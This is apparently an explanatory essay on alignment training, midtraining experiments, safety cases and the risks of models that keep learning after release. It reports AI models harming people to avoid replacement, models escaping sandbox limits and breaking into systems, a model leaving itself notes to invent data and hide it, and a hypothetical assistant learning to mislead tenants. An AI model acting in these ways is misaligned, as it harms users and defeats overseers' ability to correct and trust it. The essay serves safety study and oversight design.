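OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a character and an order of priorities that are supposed to govern whatever a model picks up, but neither sets an objective for the process by which the model works out a new task from a prompt. Some of the priorities restrict that learning. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives instructions inside a quoted web page or an attached file no authority by default, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat such instructions as information, not commands. So the model may learn what a file contains, but the file's author is not supposed to gain control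 of the model. This is the kind of limit that the permitted-class view requires.

Anthropic also directly addresses change through reflection. It hopes Claude will think carefully about its core values and find that it endorses them, reaching "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium", and it wants to know if Claude disagrees. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post about models that keep learning after release, quotes this passage as a reason to expect that models will reflect on their goals. In the passage, Anthropic states the result it hopes for but does not explain why reflection would lead to it.

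A description of character also mostly describes conduct, so many different models could fit it. The same objection applies to OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher.

### Testing a nudge with cheese

Li and colleagues suspect that alignment training often fails in new situations because demonstrations underspecify the generalization the developers intended. Their toy example is a set of conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and expresses similar tastes. The same conversations could come from an assistant that cares about affordability, one that favours American things, or one with no values beyond its opinions about cheese.

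Their remedy is to train the model, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on varied synthetic documents that discuss the developers' specification and the reasons behind it. In a training story, the demonstrations would be a constraint, because the model has to fit them, and the documents would be a nudge towards one of the models that fit them.

To test this, they wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that received the documents without the cheese conversations generalized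 less well. Since the conversations were identical, the difference between the two copies must come from the documents. A developer needs this kind of evidence to know whether a nudge changed what a model learned.

The group then tested a safety-relevant scenario in which a model works as an email agent at a company and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why reasoning that the end justifies the means can fail for a model with limited knowledge. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short exchanges of one question and one answer, quite unlike the email work in the test.

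With both the documents and the examples, the rate of harmful conduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba. The group also fine-tuned the models without the documents, on examples that included written-out reasoning, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment method. The rates were then 48% and 14%.

This experiment bears on learning within a conversation, because the model finds out about its replacement by reading. The specification gives the model no separate aim for beliefs it forms this way. Its reasons should still apply once the model has formed those beliefs, and in these scenarios they mostly did.

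The advantage shrank when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 examples to 80,000. At the upper end, Qwen3-32B did about as well from examples with written-out reasoning alone as it did with the documents added. Both rates were close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods. The group concedes that midtraining might add little when a developer trains heavily on reasoning, as the largest companies do. Their informal aim is a model that does the right thing for the right reasons, but these rates measure only what the models did.

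A further experiment compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another added an explanation of each, and the last broke each rule into many narrower ones, to about the same length as the explanations. The trained models sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy in their reasoning to justify harming someone. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that keeps learning will meet many cases its rules don't mention, so how it interprets its rules matters more than it would for a model with a narrow job.

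### A nudge that faded

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results from a set-up closer to commercial training. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, mostly fiction, mock news and mock papers, in which AI systems face a choice and behave well. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which they behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions that need reasoning, without any safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

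On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In tests that used ordinary chat, the versions with good and bad examples scored similarly on all but two measures. The version with good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, and the version with bad examples did better on a benchmark of sustained concern for human well-being. On tests of agents that could secretly break rules or cheat at impossible programming tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

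Oddly, the model behaved at least as well in the chat tests after training on either set of documents as it did without them. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suggest that documents about good or bad AI conduct might make the subject more salient, so that the model learns desirable habits more efficiently from later training. If so, a developer who had tried only the good examples would have seen an improvement but been wrong about its cause, and the rationale written for the training would have been false.

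These results don't refute those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups tested different claims. Li's group trained on documents explaining a specification, then on demonstrations of the conduct it describes. OpenAI trained on documents describing AI systems in fictional situations, then trained for skill. OpenAI allows that 340 million tokens (pieces of words) may not have been enough, but Li's group got its effect with 41 million. The kind of document and the training that follows it seem likelier explanations for the different results than quantity. Neither group tried specification documents followed by demonstrations and then long reinforcement learning, which is roughly what a company would have to do.

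In OpenAI's tests furthest from the documents, further reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents did. This matters here mainly because the reinforcement learning came later. A rationale that relies on an early stage of training therefore has to include a reason why that stage's effect will survive the later ones, and anything the model learns after release comes later still.

### What must a developer argue before training continues?

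OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

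The proposal followed two events that summer. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around limits on their internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study model behaviour and check its safeguards.

The guidelines list topics to cover more than they set a single claim to prove, but the claims are easy to infer. One is that the training doesn't reward the wrong conduct. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should have people and AI agents review the training data, and should adjust the automatic graders to penalize cheating. They should hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. They should also measure whether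 models can tell that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. They also have to show that the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the model works, would contain it, and that live monitoring would pause a run before an agent did damage.

The blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* adds that the documentation should include internal dissent, in the form of accounts written in advance of how the run might go wrong, and a complete statement of the remaining risk. Under the outline, any one of several senior managers could veto the run.

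Only part of this is a training rationale. A sandbox works the same way whether or not training produced the intended model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and that alignment matters more as models gain access to the outside world. A developer could therefore make a convincing safety case for a training run without having a training goal. The claim that the model has the right character becomes important at release, when the model also starts to meet situations its developers did not choose.

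One claim under outside review comes close to a rationale. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes an agreement under which Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will first assess the claim that training did not incentivize subversion. That claim is worth checking, but it is weaker than the claim that training didn't produce subversion. In the maze with red doors, for example, training could produce an interest in red things that the developers never set out to reward.

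The guidelines do cover one kind of learner below the model in training. Companies use models to generate training data and to grade other models, so a fault in one can pass to the next. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes a recommendation that developers be able to identify every such use of a misaligned model and remove its effects. A record of these uses lets developers repair the damage once they know the first model was misaligned, but they need another way to find that out.

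Thezvi calls the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list but does not think following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of risks. That worry applies especially to unintended inner learners, which nobody would think to list.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or by the public. By November, OpenAI had added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also monitors frontier models in most of the settings where people use them. But the reviews take place only when a model reaches a new stage, and there is no later stage after public release to trigger another.

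### When the model that people tested is no longer the one they use

A released model can change in two ways. It can save notes and read them in later sessions, as many agents already do, or a developer can keep updating its weights. Let θₜ be the weights and mₜ the saved notes at the start of conversation t, and let xₜ be the user's input. The model's output is

yₜ = f(θₜ, mₜ, xₜ)

and afterwards an update rule U produces the next state:

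(θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Developers examine the model at the start, with weights θ₀ and notes m₀. Their story covers later conversations only if it also describes the update rule U. That rule may be a few lines of code that add text to a file, or it may be another round of gradient descent. Nested Learning would count the notes as one more level with its own speed, but knowing that speed isn't enough to predict what the notes will contain.

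Suppose a letting agency uses an assistant to answer tenants. In the first week, the assistant tells them plainly that repairs are running late. Some reply angrily, and it saves a note: "Avoid mentioning repair times." In the second week, it reads the note and follows it. Its weights haven't changed, so the training story describes them as accurately as before, but tenants now get misleading answers.

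Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports a similar case in testing, in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI found that models often followed this kind of instruction to conceal mistakes, but cautioned that its reports covered single cases and did not show how common such cases were.

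Long use can also expose problems that were present from the beginning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model internally saw failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. It attributed the failures to persistence, which gives a model more chances to do something unwanted, so they are only indirect evidence about learning.

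Better testing before release would be of limited help. A developer can fill an assistant's memory with invented notes, but after months of real use, each note partly results from what the assistant did because of earlier notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that these causal chains are much harder to simulate than a large volume of notes. Testing the assistant again at regular intervals avoids the problem but costs money.

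### Three routes to different goals

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a model's goals could change after release. In the first, developers lose control over how the model generalizes. Before release, they can remove training tasks that encourage bad habits and add others that reinforce good ones. After release, the model learns from whatever job it has, which is in effect a new phase of training to do that job well. Jobs change people in the same way. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The post cites an agent that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI wrote it. A training story that ends at release gives no rationale for this later phase, even if its account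 of the original training was right.

The post's second route is reflection. Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for an agent coming to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler, broader value. Someone with ordinary moral views might notice that many of them concern welfare, and become a utilitarian who cares mainly about maximizing welfare. An assistant could start doing this because two of its goals conflict. If helping a user would mean being less than honest, the assistant has to rank helpfulness and honesty, and it may save the ranking for next time. A chatbot without memory loses any such conclusion when the conversation ends.

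Researchers disagree about how likely this is, as the post acknowledges. A model might reflect on how to achieve its goals without ever questioning them, just as an accountant can look for a better way to file a tax return without doubting that it should be filed. The reply is that planning often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so the model will have a habit of questioning goals. It is unclear whether that habit would extend to its highest goals. Such changes in goals need not be bad, and Anthropic invites some of them. But developers can't use a demonstration to reward the result of reasoning the model hasn't done yet, so they have little to base a rationale on.

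The last route is spread from one running copy of a model to another. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can already work from the same file of notes, and future systems may share memories or weight updates more widely. Mallen argues that this favours some values over others. A copy with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, while a copy whose only goal is to finish its task does not, so the first kind spreads even if it starts out rare. In the evidence so far, people did the copying. For example, a chatbot persona persuaded users to post prompts that would call it up elsewhere. Spread between copies also doesn't fit the picture of nested levels, because a learner may get a goal from another learner at its own level. A training story that only covers how each learner was produced by the one above it would miss this.

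The routes can also combine. An agent might acquire a bad habit at work, turn it into a general principle when it reflects, and save the principle where other copies will read it.

### Readable notes and opaque weights

How much of this a developer could notice or undo depends on two properties of the updates. Updates are bounded if the model can't move arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and readable if people can see what the model has learned, as they can with notes in plain language. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes all the risks it covers as much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque, as continuing changes to the weights are likely to be. It treats both properties as matters of degree.

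In the letting agency, a manager who opened the file would see the note about repair times and delete it. If the same lesson had gone into the weights, the manager would have to notice the pattern in the replies, and removing it might mean going back to an older version and losing everything else the assistant had learned since.

Readable notes also have weaknesses. A note can look innocent and still do harm. For example, "keep replies short" might lead the assistant to leave out the delay just as effectively. An agent whose personality is stored in a few text files is also easy to copy, since nobody has to steal its weights. The post still describes opaque shared memory as more worrying.

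Developers may be unable to choose the safer kind. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models can do open-ended learning, such as founding one new field of science after another, and argues that if they can, they will need to update their weights. Most office work may require much less learning than that.

### Three remedies

One response is to write a story for the update process U. Let K be the set of states, meaning weights and notes together, that the developers would accept. The story must claim that the released model starts in K and that U never leads from a state in K to one outside it, whatever users type. If both claims hold, every later state is also acceptable, by the same reasoning as in the inductive clause for successors.

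Nobody knows how to describe K for weights in a form that anyone could check, but a developer can begin to do so for notes. The developer might let the agency's assistant save facts about tenants and preferences about format, and use a filter to reject any note about what to leave out. Because the notes are text, the filter can examine what the assistant kept as well as what it saw. The filter would reject the note about repair times but probably pass the one about short replies, so the claim about U would be false in at least that case.

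Another remedy is to repeat the character training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount each day before the model goes back to work. Repeating the training fits OpenAI's midtraining result, in which later training outweighed earlier shaping, because it puts the shaping last again. How well this works depends on how much of the model's drift from its intended character each session removes. Suppose a day's work adds one unit of drift, and each night's training removes a fixed share of the total. If the share is half, the drift after each night's training settles at one unit, and if it is a tenth, at nine. Without this training, the drift would reach 100 units after 100 days.

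That calculation assumes that the nightly training corrects the drift that matters. The tenants' assistant could be perfectly honest in the training conversations and still avoid the subject of repairs with tenants. Like Leike's proposal to retrain on new tasks, this remedy needs a reliable signal from the situations where the model goes wrong. The post also points out that a model that can keep learning new skills may not be equally able to keep learning good conduct.

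Developers could instead limit the drift directly, for instance by requiring that no type of behaviour becomes more than one percentage point more common than in the tested version. If that version misled 0.1% of tenants, the updated one could mislead up to 1.1%, which over 10,000 conversations a day is 110 tenants instead of 10. The limit must be measured from the tested version, because a limit of one point from yesterday's version would allow a change of 30 points in a month. Developers would also have to measure rare situations separately, since a model can stay close to the tested version on ordinary messages and still behave very differently when a tenant reports a gas leak.

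Limiting drift blocks useful learning as well as harmful learning, so it makes a model less competitive. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that open-source developers will release agents without such limits once continual learning is widespread, which could push companies to do the same. It also describes a compromise in which a company keeps its freely learning agent mostly internal, releases frequent snapshots of it, and tests each snapshot before release. A story about a finished model would then fit the public versions fairly well, but the company's own staff would be working with an agent that had kept learning since its last test.
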